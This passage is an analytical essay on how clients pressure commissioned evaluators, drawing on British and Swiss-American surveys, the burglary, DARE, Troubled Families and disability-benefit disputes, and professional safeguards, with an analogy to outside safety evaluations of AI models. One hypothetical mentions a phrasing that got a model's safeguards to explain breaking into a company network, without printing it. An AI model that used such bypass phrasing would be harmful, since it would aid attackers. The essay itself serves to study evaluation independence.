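Both sides could be telling the truth. A few demanding clients can pressure many evaluators, and those clients may not have answered. The question would also miss an evaluator who resisted by replying "I would rather keep the original wording", because that reply accuses no one. Schmidli and colleagues also suggest that clients may present themselves in a good light, and that American evaluators may keep quiet because they doubt that speaking up would help and fear losing the next contract.

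Some clients see the problem when asked about it in general terms. Nine of 34 American clients (27%) agreed that it was hard to guarantee an evaluation's independence without having too much influence on the evaluator themselves, and seven of 36 Swiss clients (19%) raised the same difficulty. But a client who never hears an objection has little reason to think a particular request went too far, and may make it again to the next evaluator.

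This silence makes complaints a very weak way of detecting pressure. Suppose clients pressure the evaluator in 10% of evaluations, and one in 20 pressured evaluators complains. About 9.5% of the evaluations without a complaint would still have involved pressure, so an outsider would learn almost nothing from the absence of a complaint. A developer's statement that no evaluator has ever objected to its conduct would be equally uninformative unless evaluators could object without risking future work.

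A list of requested changes is better evidence, because it does not depend on anyone feeling pressured, but it should quote the client's requests and give the reason for each. If the evaluator records only "minor edits requested", readers cannot check whether the edits were minor.

### Three comments on a draft

Suppose that an outside team has tested a new AI model and sent the draft report to the developer, which replies with three comments.

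In the first, the draft says that the model could use 200,000 tokens on each task, and the developer says that the limit was 100,000. A token is a fragment of text, often part of a word, and the limit caps how much text the model can process while it works. The evaluator can check the figure against its own logs. If the developer is right, it is not knowingly misleading anyone, the correction improves the report, and scientific standards require it. All three answers are then no, so the comment is betterment. The evaluator may also have to change its conclusions, because a model limited to fewer tokens may have performed below its real ability.

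A series of such corrections can still bias a report. Suppose five errors in a draft make the model look safer than it is and five make it look more dangerous. If the developer points out only the errors that make the model look more dangerous, each correction makes the text more accurate, but the remaining errors all favour the developer. The three questions would not reveal this, because they apply to one comment at a time. An evaluator who receives several corrections that all favour the developer should also look for errors that favour it.

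The model's safeguards failed one of six tests. In its second comment, the developer asks the evaluator to move that test from the main text to an appendix, which it surely knows fewer people will read. The answers about quality and standards depend on the developer's reason. If the test used an outdated version of the model, an appendix may be the right place for it, but any test that version passed should go there too. If the developer's only reason is that the result looks bad, the move would make the report worse. In either case, a summary saying that the safeguards passed every test would be false.

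*Outcome Reporting Bias in Government-Sponsored Policy Evaluations* describes similar choices faced by British evaluators, who had to agree with officials on what to report and how. The government's handbook offered only a few tips on this. With so little guidance, almost any arrangement of the results can look reasonable afterwards. The evaluator in the example would be in a stronger position if, before testing, it had decided which results belonged in the main text.

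Finally, the developer asks the evaluator to delete a result, saying it is confidential. The draft describes a way of phrasing requests that got the model to explain how to break into a company's network. Publishing the exact phrasing could help attackers, so the evaluator has good reason to cut it. But readers also need to know that the safeguard failed. The evaluator can remove the phrasing, keep the finding and state that it has left out some details, so that the report's conclusion still matches the evidence.

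If the developer insists that the failure itself is confidential, deleting it would still give readers a false picture of the model's safeguards. The answer to the accordance question is therefore yes, even if the developer sincerely believes that the secrecy is justified. The evaluator could avoid misleading readers by withdrawing its overall verdict on the safeguards and saying that it cannot publish one. Commercial secrets are harder to judge than dangerous instructions because the evaluator may not know what the developer's rivals have already worked out. In that case, who makes the final decision depends on the contract's review clause.

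## At which stage pressure changes the result

By the time a client comments on a draft, it has usually chosen the subject of the evaluation, and often the questions and methods as well. To find out which of these decisions affects the result, LSE GV314 Group and Page asked British academics about their dealings with government departments at each step, from the choice of topic to the final draft. Reports were much more likely to support the government's policy when officials had helped to set the questions. Requests to change the draft made no visible difference to the verdict, although the survey could have missed a real effect.

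### The British study, stage by stage

The group consisted of Edward Page, a professor of public policy at the London School of Economics, and undergraduates taking his course on research in government. In autumn 2011 they searched online for reports that departments had commissioned since 2005. They found 215, of which academics had written or co-written 95. They emailed 357 academics, including some whose university web pages mentioned such work, and 204 (57%) filled in the questionnaire. Researchers at commercial firms had ignored the group's early approaches, so the survey covers only academics, who probably depend less on the next government contract than consultancies do.

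Respondents said whether their own report had broadly supported the policy. The share who said yes varied with what had happened at each stage.

| Stage | What happened | Reports supporting the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the questions | Researchers set them (43 respondents) | 23% |
| | Government set them (80) | 50% |
| | Both set them together (44) | 57% |
| Managing the work | Researcher thought the amount of contact with officials was right | 48% |
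| | Researcher thought there was too much | 40% |
| Finishing the draft | Government asked for no substantial changes (80) | 46% |
| | Government asked, and they compromised (58) | 52% |
| | Government asked, and the researcher made the changes (13) | 15% |
| | Government asked, and the researcher refused (4) | 50% |

Respondents thought departments were cautious in choosing topics. Only 31% agreed that government was often prepared to commission research that might expose a policy's shortcomings, and 49% disagreed. But 71% of the 215 reports dealt with pilots or with policies less than three years old, which reflected on the government's own record. The group had no list of the programmes that departments had decided not to evaluate, so it could not directly measure how selective they were.

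Among respondents, 45% said the department already had a clear idea of the precise questions, 27% had received only a broad idea and worked out the questions themselves, and 26% had developed them jointly with officials. Some described interference that went well beyond choosing a question. Officials would not let one team compare the programme with a realistic control group in its experiment, and the answer was "not worth having". In another study, officials replaced the whole sample of case studies with one that favoured people sympathetic to the policy. An interviewee recalled being told at the outset that the report was supposed to show the programme was cost-effective.

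There was less friction during fieldwork. Most respondents (73%) were content with the amount of contact they had with officials, and 17% thought there was too much. This second group was slightly less likely to write a supportive report, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Several respondents said they got on best with the officials in charge of research, who sometimes protected them from colleagues responsible for the policy. Steering groups could be more awkward. One researcher had to discuss a critical draft in front of people whose livelihoods depended on the scheme.

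Officials applied pressure again at the draft stage. They asked 52% of respondents for at least one substantial change, meaning one that would affect the interpretation of the findings or the weight given to them. Of the 89 people who received such a request, 74% compromised, 20% made the changes and 5% refused. One respondent described an official who demanded an extra set of figures, expecting them to make the programme look good, and then wanted them taken out when they didn't. The researcher refused, and the department's team emailed or telephoned four or five times a day until the figures were removed from the executive summary.

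Respondents who described their compromises mostly said they had given way on wording but not on substance. Page told Times Higher Education (*Government-commissioned researchers 'leaned on'*, 2013) that government was "trying it on", but he did not think it was necessarily bad for an academic to make a report less astringent.

The group also counted how many of its three pressures (over the questions, the contact and the draft) each person had faced. Among people who had faced two or three, 50% wrote supportive reports, compared with 42% of those who had faced one or none. That difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.34). The weak result is not surprising, because the count combines one factor that had a strong link with supportive reports and two that had none.

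### How large the gap might be

The reports for which government set the questions were 27 percentage points more likely to be supportive than those for which researchers did. With only 43 people in one group and 80 in the other, that figure is imprecise. The usual formula for the margin of error gives:

1.96 × √(0.23 × 0.77 ÷ 43 + 0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 80) ≈ 0.17

The true gap could therefore be between about 10 and 44 points. At 10 points, government involvement in the questions would be one influence among many, while at 44 it would nearly triple the share of supportive reports.

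Even this range is probably too narrow, because the formula treats every respondent as a separate case. The 95 academic reports had 251 named authors, an average of 2.6 each, so some respondents must have been describing the same project. At a 57% response rate, there would be about 1.5 respondents per report. If co-authors always gave the same answers, the range would widen to roughly 6 to 47 points, which is still above zero.

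Joint question-setting produced the highest share of supportive reports, at 57%, compared with 50% when the government set the questions alone. If government control were what mattered, shared control should have fallen between government control and researchers working alone, but the 7-point difference could easily be chance. With the two groups combined, 52% of reports involving government were supportive, 29 points more than when researchers worked alone. The reported link between government involvement and supportive reports was significant at the 0.001 level. An official's presence may be enough to rule out the most awkward questions, whether or not the official dictates the rest.

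The survey can rule out little about the effect of requests to change drafts. Adding up LSE GV314 Group and Page's figures for all respondents whom officials had asked for changes gives about 34 supportive reports out of 75, or 45%, compared with 46% for those whom officials left alone. The margin of error on that difference is about 16 points, so draft requests could have made reports 15 points more likely to be supportive, or 17 points less likely, without the survey clearly showing it. Question-setting still looks like the stronger influence. The gap in supportive reports for question-setting is about 28 points larger than the gap for draft requests. The margin of error on that comparison is about 23 points if the two gaps are independent, which is only roughly true because they involve the same people.

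### Other explanations for the gap

Departments may write precise questions for programmes they already understand. A ministry that has run a scheme for years, and has monitoring data suggesting that it works, knows what it wants to ask. If a new scheme seems to be in trouble, the ministry might give researchers a broad brief to find out why. Reports on the first scheme would then be more favourable because the scheme was better, not because the ministry controlled the questions. The survey could not distinguish between these explanations because, to keep respondents anonymous, the group did not ask about the precise topic of each evaluation.

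Departments may also leave the questions to senior academics with strong views, who would have been critical under any brief. Memory could also contribute, since researchers who wrote critical reports may remember being free to ask what they liked, while those whose reports pleased the department may remember more of its help.

As the group points out, a supportive report can also be right. Nobody knows what share of these policies deserved support, so the 50% might be too high, the 23% too low, or both. Academics who choose their own questions may look for faults. Settling this would require giving comparable programmes to two sets of evaluators, randomly choosing which set answers the client's questions, and comparing the verdicts.

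Page singles out the specification of the research at the outset as the most effective constraint on its conclusions. This fairly describes the survey, in which no other stage had a comparable link with the verdict. It is plausible but unproven that the specification influenced the verdict.

### How an effect of draft requests could disappear

Clients have more reason to ask for changes to a critical draft than to a supportive one, and this can completely hide the effect of their requests. Suppose evaluators write 100 drafts, of which 60 are critical and 40 supportive. Clients ask for changes to 50 of them: 35 critical and 15 supportive. Ten of the critical drafts become supportive reports as a result, so 25 of these 50 end up supportive. Of the 50 drafts the clients left alone, 25 were supportive from the start. A survey of the final reports would find that 50% were supportive in both groups,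 even though the requests had reversed ten verdicts.

The figures for researchers who simply made the changes fit this explanation. Only two of those 13 wrote supportive reports, the lowest share of any group. Their reports were probably so critical to begin with that the changes could not make them supportive, since giving in to the government is unlikely to make a report more critical. But 13 people are too few to be sure.

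The survey's measure of success was also coarse, because a report could lose its most damaging page and still be critical overall. For example, a minister or journalist who read only the executive summary would not have seen the figures that disappeared from it, but the researcher could truthfully say that the report's overall verdict was unchanged.

### Budgets and prescribed methods

A client can also limit what an evaluation can find by restricting its money, time and methods. The LSE group draws on Salisbury and colleagues' *Making the most of evaluation* (2011) and their earlier report for the Department of Health, which reviewed evaluations of reforms to community health services in England. Salisbury and colleagues found that the budgets, timetables and methods set by departments could stop evaluators from reaching a clear judgement on whether a policy worked, even when the evaluation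 was meant to deliver one. Departments asked for providers' comments and general measures of satisfaction instead of a comparison between people who had received a service and similar people who had not. These tend to give more favourable results than a controlled trial.

Suppose, for example, that a job-training course raises the share of trainees in work from 40% to 45%, and a ministry pays for a study of 200 trainees and 200 similar people who didn't take it. The margin of error would be about 10 points, so the evaluator would probably have to report no clear effect. Detecting a five-point improvement reliably would take about 1,500 people in each group. If the small study also finds that 90% of trainees enjoyed the course, that will be its most certain result and probably its headline.

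The ministry may not have planned this and may just have wanted a cheaper study. In the LSE survey, 47% of respondents agreed that government gave too much weight to keeping costs down when choosing research, and 23% disagreed. Salisbury and colleagues also found that evaluations often had no clearer purpose than a general belief that evaluation is good. A weak design can hurt the client too, because it can miss a real benefit as easily as a real failure.

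### Why questions may matter more than edits

An evaluator who is asked to change a draft already has the result and can point to the data, refuse, or bargain over the wording. An academic also has a reputation to lose by giving in. A narrow question removes these protections because the evaluator never gets the result that would need defending. If a ministry asks only whether trainees liked a training course, the evaluator can answer honestly and in full, and the report will still contain nothing about jobs, without anyone requesting a change. An AI developer limits the findings in the same way when it hires an outsider only to confirm the results of its own safety tests.

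Evaluators are also less likely to see a narrow question as pressure, because clients are entitled to decide what they want to know and most questions are reasonable on their own. Surveys about pressure to change findings would therefore have missed most of this influence.

Commissioners probably change more reports by setting the question than by editing the findings, but edits arguably mislead readers more because they are harder to detect. Anyone who reads the terms of reference can usually see that a question is narrow, and a careful reader can work out what the study left out. Outsiders cannot see an edit unless the draft survives. Critics can also commission another study to answer the missing question, whereas a softened finding may pass for the evaluator's real opinion for years.

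### Three disputes that became public

The LSE group could learn little about pressure at the publication stage. It found most of its respondents through reports that departments had published, so it was much less likely to reach evaluators whose reports departments had withheld. Three documented disputes, two British and one American, show what can happen after a client receives an unwelcome result.

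These three cases are not typical evaluations, since each became known because an evaluator, a journal or a broadcaster publicized it. Such cases can prove that a client did a particular thing and show how, but they can't show how often clients do it, because nobody has counted the evaluations that were published without trouble or those that were never published. They also over-represent the last stages of an evaluation. An evaluator can leak a finding the client dislikes, but has nothing to leak if the client kept the question out of the study. Three disputes over publication are therefore no evidence that client pressure matters more at publication than when the questions are chosen.

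### The Home Office and burglary, 1999–2004

In 1999 the Home Office, the British interior ministry, began funding 63 local projects to reduce burglary. The projects were part of a £250 million crime programme that set aside a tenth of its budget for independent evaluation. Each project covered an area of 3,000 to 5,000 households with at least twice the national burglary rate, and most received about £60,000. Three university-led teams evaluated the projects. Tim Hope, a criminologist at Keele University, led one of the teams under a contract worth about £1.2 million.

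Hope's team used a statistical model of burglary over time to separate each project's effect from the general trend. Burglary was falling in most places, but the team could credit the project in only six of the 20 areas it studied, according to the Australian Institute of Criminology's summary of the results. In *Things can only get better*, Hope compares the best-known success with an embarrassing failure.

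| | Project A3 | Project C7 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in burglary in the project area | −47% | +14% |
| Change in the rest of the police district | −25% | +5% |
| Change that Hope's model attributed to the project | −37% | +39% |

The Home Office published its own analysis in the summer of 2003, before the teams' full reports. Kodz and Pease (2003), in *Reducing Burglary Initiative*, combined data from all three teams and compared burglary before and after April 1999 in 55 project areas and in the wider police areas around them. Burglary fell by 20% in the project areas and 13% in the comparison areas, a net reduction of 7%, or about 2,700 burglaries. Relative to the comparison areas, burglary fell in 40 project areas and rose in 15.

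Kodz, a Home Office researcher, and Pease, a professor working as a Home Office consultant, warned of weaknesses in this method: other local schemes might have caused some of the reduction, the projects had started at different times, and different dates gave different results. One of their four examples of a successful project, in the Stirchley district of Birmingham, had a net increase of 5% over the standard period, but a 46% reduction when they compared 2000 with 1998.

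Burglary in the project areas might also have fallen without the projects. If an area qualifies for a scheme after unusually bad years, its next few years will probably be better, a pattern called regression to the mean. Kodz and Pease mention it as one possible reason burglary sometimes started to fall before a project began. The surrounding police areas had not qualified in the same way, so comparing the project areas with them would not fully remove the effect.

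Most of the distortion happened when the research was announced. The research paper was cautious, but the press release was headlined "Groundbreaking projects crack burglary", and a minister, Hazel Blears, spoke of a "tremendous impact".

Hope had seen a draft of the paper and written to the Home Office in May 2003 to say that he would rather it did not publish the findings in that form. He then disowned the analysis at a conference session he shared with Home Office officials. In 2004 he published his objections in a journal. The Home Office read the article before publication, did not try to stop it and suggested an improvement to a table. It published the Keele team's full report that year, under a title that named the English regions involved but didn't mention burglary.

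Other work by the team fared worse, according to Hope's essay in Hope and Walters's *Critical thinking about the uses of research*. The Home Office declined to publish a report on the team's methods, although its own reviewer had struggled to find anything to criticise. The Home Office said that the report would not interest policymakers or practitioners and that it had less money for publications, but it let the team publish elsewhere. It planned to include two further reports in its own publications, which never appeared. The contract gave the Home Office first option to publish, and it never formally released the team from this obligation, so the publication of the two reports was left unresolved.

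In emails from August 2006, which Hope obtained through a data-protection request, officials wrote that many of the 80 or more reports from the wider crime programme were methodologically weak and had taken great effort to bring up to standard. They said that Hope's method was non-standard and that outside advisers had considered it weaker. Hope replied that time-series analysis is well established, and that he had never seen this advice and so had no chance to answer it.

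Most of this account comes from Hope, who was a party to the dispute, and his estimates have limits. A project area might have only a few dozen burglaries a month, so one prolific burglar moving in could make a project look harmful. The Home Office's simpler method also did not always make projects look better than Hope's model did. Subtracting the change in the surrounding district gives a 22-point reduction for A3 and a nine-point increase for C7, both smaller than the changes Hope's model estimated. But the Home Office chose only A3 from the Keele case studies to write up as a practical example, and according to Hope it never commented publicly on C7.

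The officials may have been sincere. Hope (2009), in *Evaluation of safety and crime prevention policies*, argues that scientists worry most about crediting a programme that does nothing, while policymakers worry most about abandoning one that works. A method that finds more successes can therefore seem fairer to policymakers, even if it also finds more false ones.

### The US Justice Department and DARE, 1994

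Drug Abuse Resistance Education (DARE) sends police officers into schools to teach children to refuse drugs. It began in Los Angeles in 1983 and spread across the United States. The Justice Department's research arm, the National Institute of Justice, paid the nonprofit Research Triangle Institute to review the programme. Another part of the department had helped to fund DARE's training centres.

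The review included a meta-analysis, *How Effective Is Drug Abuse Resistance Education?* (Ennett, Tobler, Ringwalt and colleagues, *American Journal of Public Health*, 1994). It pooled eight evaluations of DARE's main course and found that the course reduced drug use, shortly after the lessons, by an average of 0.06 standard deviations. An average pupil who took the course would do better than about 52% of pupils who did not, where 50% would mean no effect. Programmes that relied more on discussion and practice among the pupils did better.

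The National Institute of Justice declined to publish the full review and issued a short summary in October 1994. A spokeswoman denied that it was hiding the study and said it disagreed with one of the main findings. The finding was open to dispute because the review covered only eight evaluations, which measured only short-term effects. But disagreement justified publishing a reply rather than withholding the review, and later evidence gave the client's doubts little support. In *Project DARE*, Lynam and colleagues (1999) followed pupils for ten years and found no lasting effect on drug use.

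Despite the refusal, the result became public because the researchers were able to publish it in an independent journal, with the full method and figures. It is harder to know how many of the schools and police forces that used DARE read the article.

### Troubled Families, 2012–2016

The British government started the Troubled Families programme in 2012, after riots in English cities the previous summer. It had £448 million to help 120,000 families with problems such as crime, truancy and unemployment. Councils received part of the money for each family they "turned around", meaning the family had met targets such as those for school attendance or finding work. In 2015 the government announced that councils had turned around about 99% of the families they had aimed to help.

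The Department for Communities and Local Government had hired a group of research organisations, led by the consultancy Ecorys, to evaluate the programme. The National Institute of Economic and Social Research, an independent institute, estimated its impact by comparing families in the programme with similar families outside it. The institute found no consistent evidence of a significant effect on employment, benefit claims, school attendance or child welfare.

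These results were still unpublished in August 2016, when the BBC's *Newsnight* reported them. The department published the evaluation that October and blamed the delay on the quality of the data and the time needed to check the work. Louise Casey, who had run the programme, told a parliamentary committee that the researchers had misrepresented their own study by leaving out its limitations when they publicised it. The data did have gaps, because many councils had supplied poor records, and the study followed families for only 12 to 18 months, so it could have missed a slower improvement. In December 2016 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee nevertheless called the delay unacceptable.

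The 99% and the finding of no clear effect can both be accurate. The department counted families whose lives had improved, while the researchers asked how many more had improved than would have done so anyway. Councils chose families in serious difficulty, and some such families recover without help. The department had defined success before the impact study began, and the 99% had been in circulation for more than a year when the evaluation came out.

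## Professional safeguards in program evaluation and whether they work

Evaluators and their larger clients have developed many safeguards against pressure from clients. Some are codes of conduct, which usually carry no penalty and leave the client in control of the money, the questions and publication. Pressure is common even where evaluators know these codes well. Other safeguards take a particular decision away from the client, such as whether to publish. These are more promising in principle, but there is little evidence of their effect. The British department that held back the Troubled Families evaluation in 2016 already had a rule that it should publish research promptly, but the rule had no effect until Parliament stepped in.

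### Codes for evaluators

The American Evaluation Association's *Guiding Principles* (2018) have five headings: systematic inquiry, competence, integrity, respect for people, and common good and equity. Under integrity, evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest before accepting a job, record any changes to the agreed plan, and object to anything likely to produce misleading conclusions. If they can't resolve the problem, they should consult colleagues and, if necessary, turn down the work.

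The *Program Evaluation Standards*, written by a Joint Committee of North American professional bodies, describe a good study more than a good evaluator. IPDET's *Evaluation Ethics, Politics, Standards, and Guiding Principles* (2007), a training module, lists the four headings of an older edition: utility, feasibility, propriety and accuracy. Propriety covers disclosure of findings, conflicts of interest and formal agreements, in which the client and the evaluator write down what each will do. The third edition (2011) added a heading for evaluation accountability, which includes having someone evaluate the evaluation.

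Most of these duties fall on the evaluator, so a client can apply pressure without breaking any of them. The formal agreement binds both sides, but a client with more bargaining power can use it to secure control over the report.

The American codes are also weakly enforced. Evaluators in the United States don't need a licence, so they can't lose one for breaching a code. Suppose a client wants a critical chapter removed, and refusing would cut the evaluator's chance of a £200,000 follow-up contract from 60% to 30%. Refusing would cost £60,000 in expected income. Agreeing would breach the code, but the only consequences would be a bad conscience and a small risk to the evaluator's reputation. A code can still help, because an evaluator who cites a published standard can present a refusal as a professional duty.

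Most evaluators know their society's standards and try to follow them, according to Social Science Space. Yet many still face pressure. Codes may still be useful, because their main purpose is to change how evaluators respond to it. In a survey of American evaluators, respondents said that few episodes of pressure ended in misrepresentation, but the survey had no comparison group working without a code, so it cannot show whether the code helped.

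### Standards for the organisations that commission evaluations

Aid agencies have standards that cover both commissioners and evaluators. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, published its *Quality Standards for Development Evaluation* in 2010 after a three-year trial. The standards apply to every stage of an evaluation, although a determined client could evade most of them.

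| Step | What the standards ask for | How a client could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of reference | Both sides agree on a document setting out the purpose, scope, methods, time and money. | The client settles the questions before it hires anyone. |
| Picking the evaluator | The client follows an open and transparent procedure. | The client writes selection criteria that favour a sympathetic firm. |
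| Access and fieldwork | The evaluator works without interference and can see all relevant information. | The client decides what is relevant. |
| Client comments | The evaluator checks disputed facts and prints comments on interpretation word for word. | The client makes its comments by telephone. |
| Final report | The evaluator lists the original questions and any revisions, and reports any obstruction that may have affected the findings. | The evaluator, hoping for more work, leaves the obstruction out. |
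| Follow-up | Managers respond formally to the recommendations, and the organisation tracks what they agreed to do. | Managers agree to everything and do little. |

The duty to list revised questions is valuable because, in the British survey, question-setting was the stage most closely linked to favourable reports. Readers will find out if a ministry replaces "Did trainees find work?" with "Did trainees like the course?" halfway through, but not if it chose the second question from the start. Members of the evaluation team may also dissociate themselves from a judgement they disagree with, so a client that persuades the team leader has not necessarily persuaded the whole team.

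The standards are not mandatory. The OECD reviews its members' evaluation systems against a separate set of principles from 1991.

The United Nations Evaluation Group (UNEG), a network of UN agencies' evaluation units, puts more emphasis on where the evaluation office sits within an organisation. Under UNEG's *Norms and Standards for Evaluation* (2016), the office should be separate from management, set its own agenda and be adequately funded. Its head should be able to publish reports without undue influence, and its evaluators should not have to fear for their careers. Evaluation staff and consultants must also sign a UNEG code of conduct that commits them to independent judgement.

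UNEG members promise only to implement the norms "progressively", and according to the preamble, full alignment may not be possible for every agency. The norms also let an agency's governing body "and/or" its executive head appoint the head of evaluation, so the executive head, who is in charge of the programmes, can alone choose the person who will evaluate them.

### Evaluation offices that report to a board

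The World Bank has had a separate evaluation office since 1973. According to the *World Bank Group Evaluation Profile* (2016), the head of this office, the Independent Evaluation Group (IEG), reports directly to the Bank's Board of Executive Directors. A committee of the board oversees the office. IEG evaluates projects, country programmes and whole sectors, and checks programme units' evaluations of their own work.

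Under this arrangement, the manager of a failing road project has no evaluation contract to offer or withhold. The manager also can't protect the project by commissioning a study with easier questions, because the office plans its own work. Most other safeguards leave the choice of subject and questions to the client.

Managers still have some influence. When IEG checks a self-evaluation, it starts from an account written by the people responsible for the project and relies partly on their records. The board is not a neutral client either, since it approves the Bank's lending and may not welcome a finding that it approved a bad project.

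Evaluators inside a large organisation can also have personal ties to the people they judge. The Evaluation Cooperation Group (ECG), a network of development banks' evaluation offices, has a template for assessing such an office's independence. One criterion is whether rules stop staff from evaluating programmes that their relatives have influence over.

The board also commissions outside reviews of the office. IEG's *External Reviews* describes one from 2022, which looked mainly at how effective the office was and how it had responded to the previous review, in 2015. These reviews can expose a weak or timid office, but they are also commissioned evaluations, and the client is the board that oversees the office.

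World Bank managers evaluate their own projects, and the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) rates the same projects, so comparing the two sets of ratings can measure some of the effect of independence. If managers' ratings are consistently higher, the gap shows how much more favourable the record would look without IEG's ratings. It would not prove that IEG's ratings were correct, since the office may have its own reasons to look strict.

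Transluce's pilot at OpenAI has one element of this design, the board committee that hears disputes, but the company still controls access.

### Publication deadlines

Government Social Research, the British civil service's network of social researchers, has a rule meant to stop departments from choosing whether to publish research. Under its *Publishing research and analysis in government* (2015), a department should announce a project once it has awarded the contract, and publish the results within 12 weeks of agreeing the final draft. If it misses the deadline, officials record the reason and notify the department's senior analyst. A named official is responsible for compliance. Analysts must also clear press releases about findings, which might have prevented the Home Office's claim that its projects "crack burglary".

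The 12 weeks begin only when the department has "received and accepted" the final draft, after any peer review and revision. If a department keeps asking for revisions, the 12 weeks never begin. The communities department's reasons for the Troubled Families delay could also have postponed their start.

Departments may also withhold research if they themselves judge that it is of poor quality or that publishing it would not be in the public interest. The public can still request a poor-quality report under freedom-of-information law. But if a department intends to publish a report, it can often refuse requests for it until publication, even if it has not set a date.

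In 2016 Sir Stephen Sedley, a retired appeal judge, reported on how government departments publish research they commission from outsiders. The campaign group Sense about Science, of which he was a trustee, had ordered the inquiry. Times Higher Education's *Publish research promptly, not when it suits you, ministers told* (2016) reports that he found widespread examples of political delay, but "no recent evidence" of departments suppressing inconvenient studies indefinitely.

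Those examples do not give a rate, and departments kept no standard records from which to calculate one. In *Missing Evidence* (2016), Sedley also describes research done inside departments as huge and, apart from its estimated total cost, unquantified. Ed Humpherson of the UK Statistics Authority told the inquiry that his organisation repeatedly had to press for publication. He took this as a sign that the principle of prompt publication might not be strongly embedded, according to Civil Service World's *Departments urged to be more transparent on policy advice*.

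Sedley recommended a central register of commissioned research. The government now has one for evaluations, and the Cabinet Office's *Evaluation Registry FAQs* tell departments to add the findings to the entry for each planned or live study. If an entry still had no findings a year after the study ended, readers would have reason to ask why. Departments should also edit the entry if the scope or method changes, but this could hide a change to the study's question unless readers can see the earlier version.

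The protocol became stricter in 2022, with a new requirement to publish research protocols and analysis plans before a study starts (Government Office for Science, *Improving the transparency of scientific evidence*, 2022). If a ministry announces that it will measure employment after 12 months, but the report opens with trainees' satisfaction, readers can see the switch. The ministry still chooses the question, but must do so publicly. It could evade the rule by publishing a plan so vague that almost any report would fit it.

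### The report on disability benefits

The Department for Work and Pensions commissioned the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen), a research institute, to interview people about their experience of disability benefits. The department received the final report in September 2020. A year later, the secretary of state told the parliamentary committee overseeing the department that she had no plans to publish it.

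When asked in the House of Lords whether this was consistent with the protocol, the government replied that the protocol "provides guidance" and that ministers decide on publication case by case, in the interests of policymaking (Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*). Stephen Timms, who chaired the committee, said the report fell within the government's own protocol (Civil Service World's *MPs to forcibly publish report on benefits system after 'repeated obstruction'*).

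Timms (2022) wrote to NatCen ordering it to hand over the report, and noted that when the department commissioned the work, everyone had expected the department to publish it. The committee published the report on 3 February 2022, about 72 weeks after the department had received it, which was six times the normal maximum.

The protocol could not force publication because the client was also responsible for enforcing it. A minister had told the Lords in 2017 that the department that commissioned the research is responsible for publication (Parallel Parliament's *Lord McNally* (2017)). A single case does not show how often departments ignore the protocol.

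A whistleblower told a journalist that the department, after seeing the first draft, asked NatCen to mention "unmet needs" less often and delete some of its analysis. A member of the public then requested that draft under freedom-of-information law. The department refused, pointing out that the protocol applies only to the agreed final draft.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates such requests, upheld the refusal. Its *Decision Notice* (2023) explains that the ICO had to judge the request as of January 2022, when the final report was still secret and nobody could have compared the two versions. The ICO accepted that officials and researchers might be less candid if they expected drafts to become public. It also reasoned that a comparison would show what had changed but not why, because the first draft did not include the department's comments. The allegation about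 "unmet needs" therefore remains unproven.

### Written responses and comments

A management response is the client's written answer to each recommendation in a report, usually accepting or rejecting it, with reasons. It lets a client that dislikes the report object without changing the text. It can also create a new reason for pressure, because managers who will have to answer a recommendation in public may try to soften it while the report is still a draft.

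A comment log covers this earlier stage by recording what the client asked for, what the evaluator did and why. It could have supplied the reasons that the ICO said were missing from the NatCen draft. The OECD standards call for evaluators to print comments on interpretation, but not a full list of changes.

Clients can avoid a log by commenting in meetings or by telephone. An evaluator could write down each oral request and send the note to the client for confirmation. The ICO's worry about candour also applies, since an official who expects to be quoted may not share a useful doubt. One compromise would be to publish only the requests that affect a finding or its prominence and let an outsider check the rest.

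### Steering groups and second evaluators

A steering group brings together people from different organisations to advise on or oversee an evaluation. If it includes independent researchers, the client has to make its demands in front of people who may object. But clients often choose the members, and may include people with a stake in the scheme being evaluated.

Review by a second evaluator, called meta-evaluation when it covers the whole study, can catch weak methods and conclusions that go beyond the data. Under the 2015 British protocol, reviewers normally get up to a month to read a report, and the researchers have at most a month to revise it. Reviewers can check the reasoning in a month but probably can't repeat the fieldwork. A reviewer who sees only the final text also won't know which findings the client persuaded the evaluator to drop.

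In the burglary dispute, a favourable review did not get Tim Hope's report on methods published, and Hope never saw the unfavourable advice that officials later cited. To protect an evaluator, a review has to go to both the evaluator and the client, and someone other than the client should choose the reviewer.

### What clients know about the standards

Many clients do not know the standards their evaluators are supposed to follow. Schmidli and colleagues found that nine of 30 American clients (30%) knew their national evaluation standards, compared with 26 of 39 Swiss clients (67%). The 37-point gap has a margin of error of about 22 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the samples were not random, and they differed in sector as well as country. The Swiss Evaluation Society also promotes its standards to clients, while American clients have no society of their own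 through which evaluators could promote standards to them.

Swiss evaluators reported no less pressure from clients than American evaluators did, which may suggest that clients' knowledge of the standards does not reduce it. However, the two questionnaires defined pressure differently.

Schmidli and colleagues conclude that familiarity with the standards makes constructive influence more likely, but the significant link they found was between constructive influence and work experience, measured by years of commissioning and number of evaluations. Clients who were more familiar with the standards expected more independence from evaluators, but this does not show that they behaved better. Only nine American clients knew the standards at all, so any link with familiarity rests on very few people. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since clients who already value independence have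 more reason to read the standards.

To test whether the standards work, a government could send them to a random half of its officials who commission evaluations, then compare how often each group asks for findings to be softened. Reliably detecting a fall from 50% to 40% would take about 385 evaluations in each group, or 770 in total. IEG produces about 60 evaluations a year, so an organisation of its size would need almost 13 years.

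The surveys also asked clients what would help to prevent disputes with evaluators.

| Measure | American clients (33) | Swiss clients (34) |
|---|---|---|
| Greater mutual understanding | 82% | 59% |
| Closer cooperation | 55% | 33% |
| A formal evaluation protocol | 46% | 6% |
| Discussing possible negative results | 39% | 18% |
| Better documentation of data | 33% | 24% |
| More emphasis on evaluators' responsibility | 30% | 18% |
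| A client statement published with the report | 18% | 12% |
| A neutral third party to intervene | 18% | 3% |
| Independent meta-evaluation | 18% | 6% |
| An internal or external reporting unit | 12% | 20% |

The two most popular measures do not reduce the client's power. They may still be worthwhile, and evaluators in both countries also named a fuller understanding of goals and roles most often when asked how to prevent pressure. But fewer disputes do not necessarily mean less distortion, because evaluators can avoid disputes by giving in immediately. A good safeguard might even increase disputes by encouraging evaluators to object.

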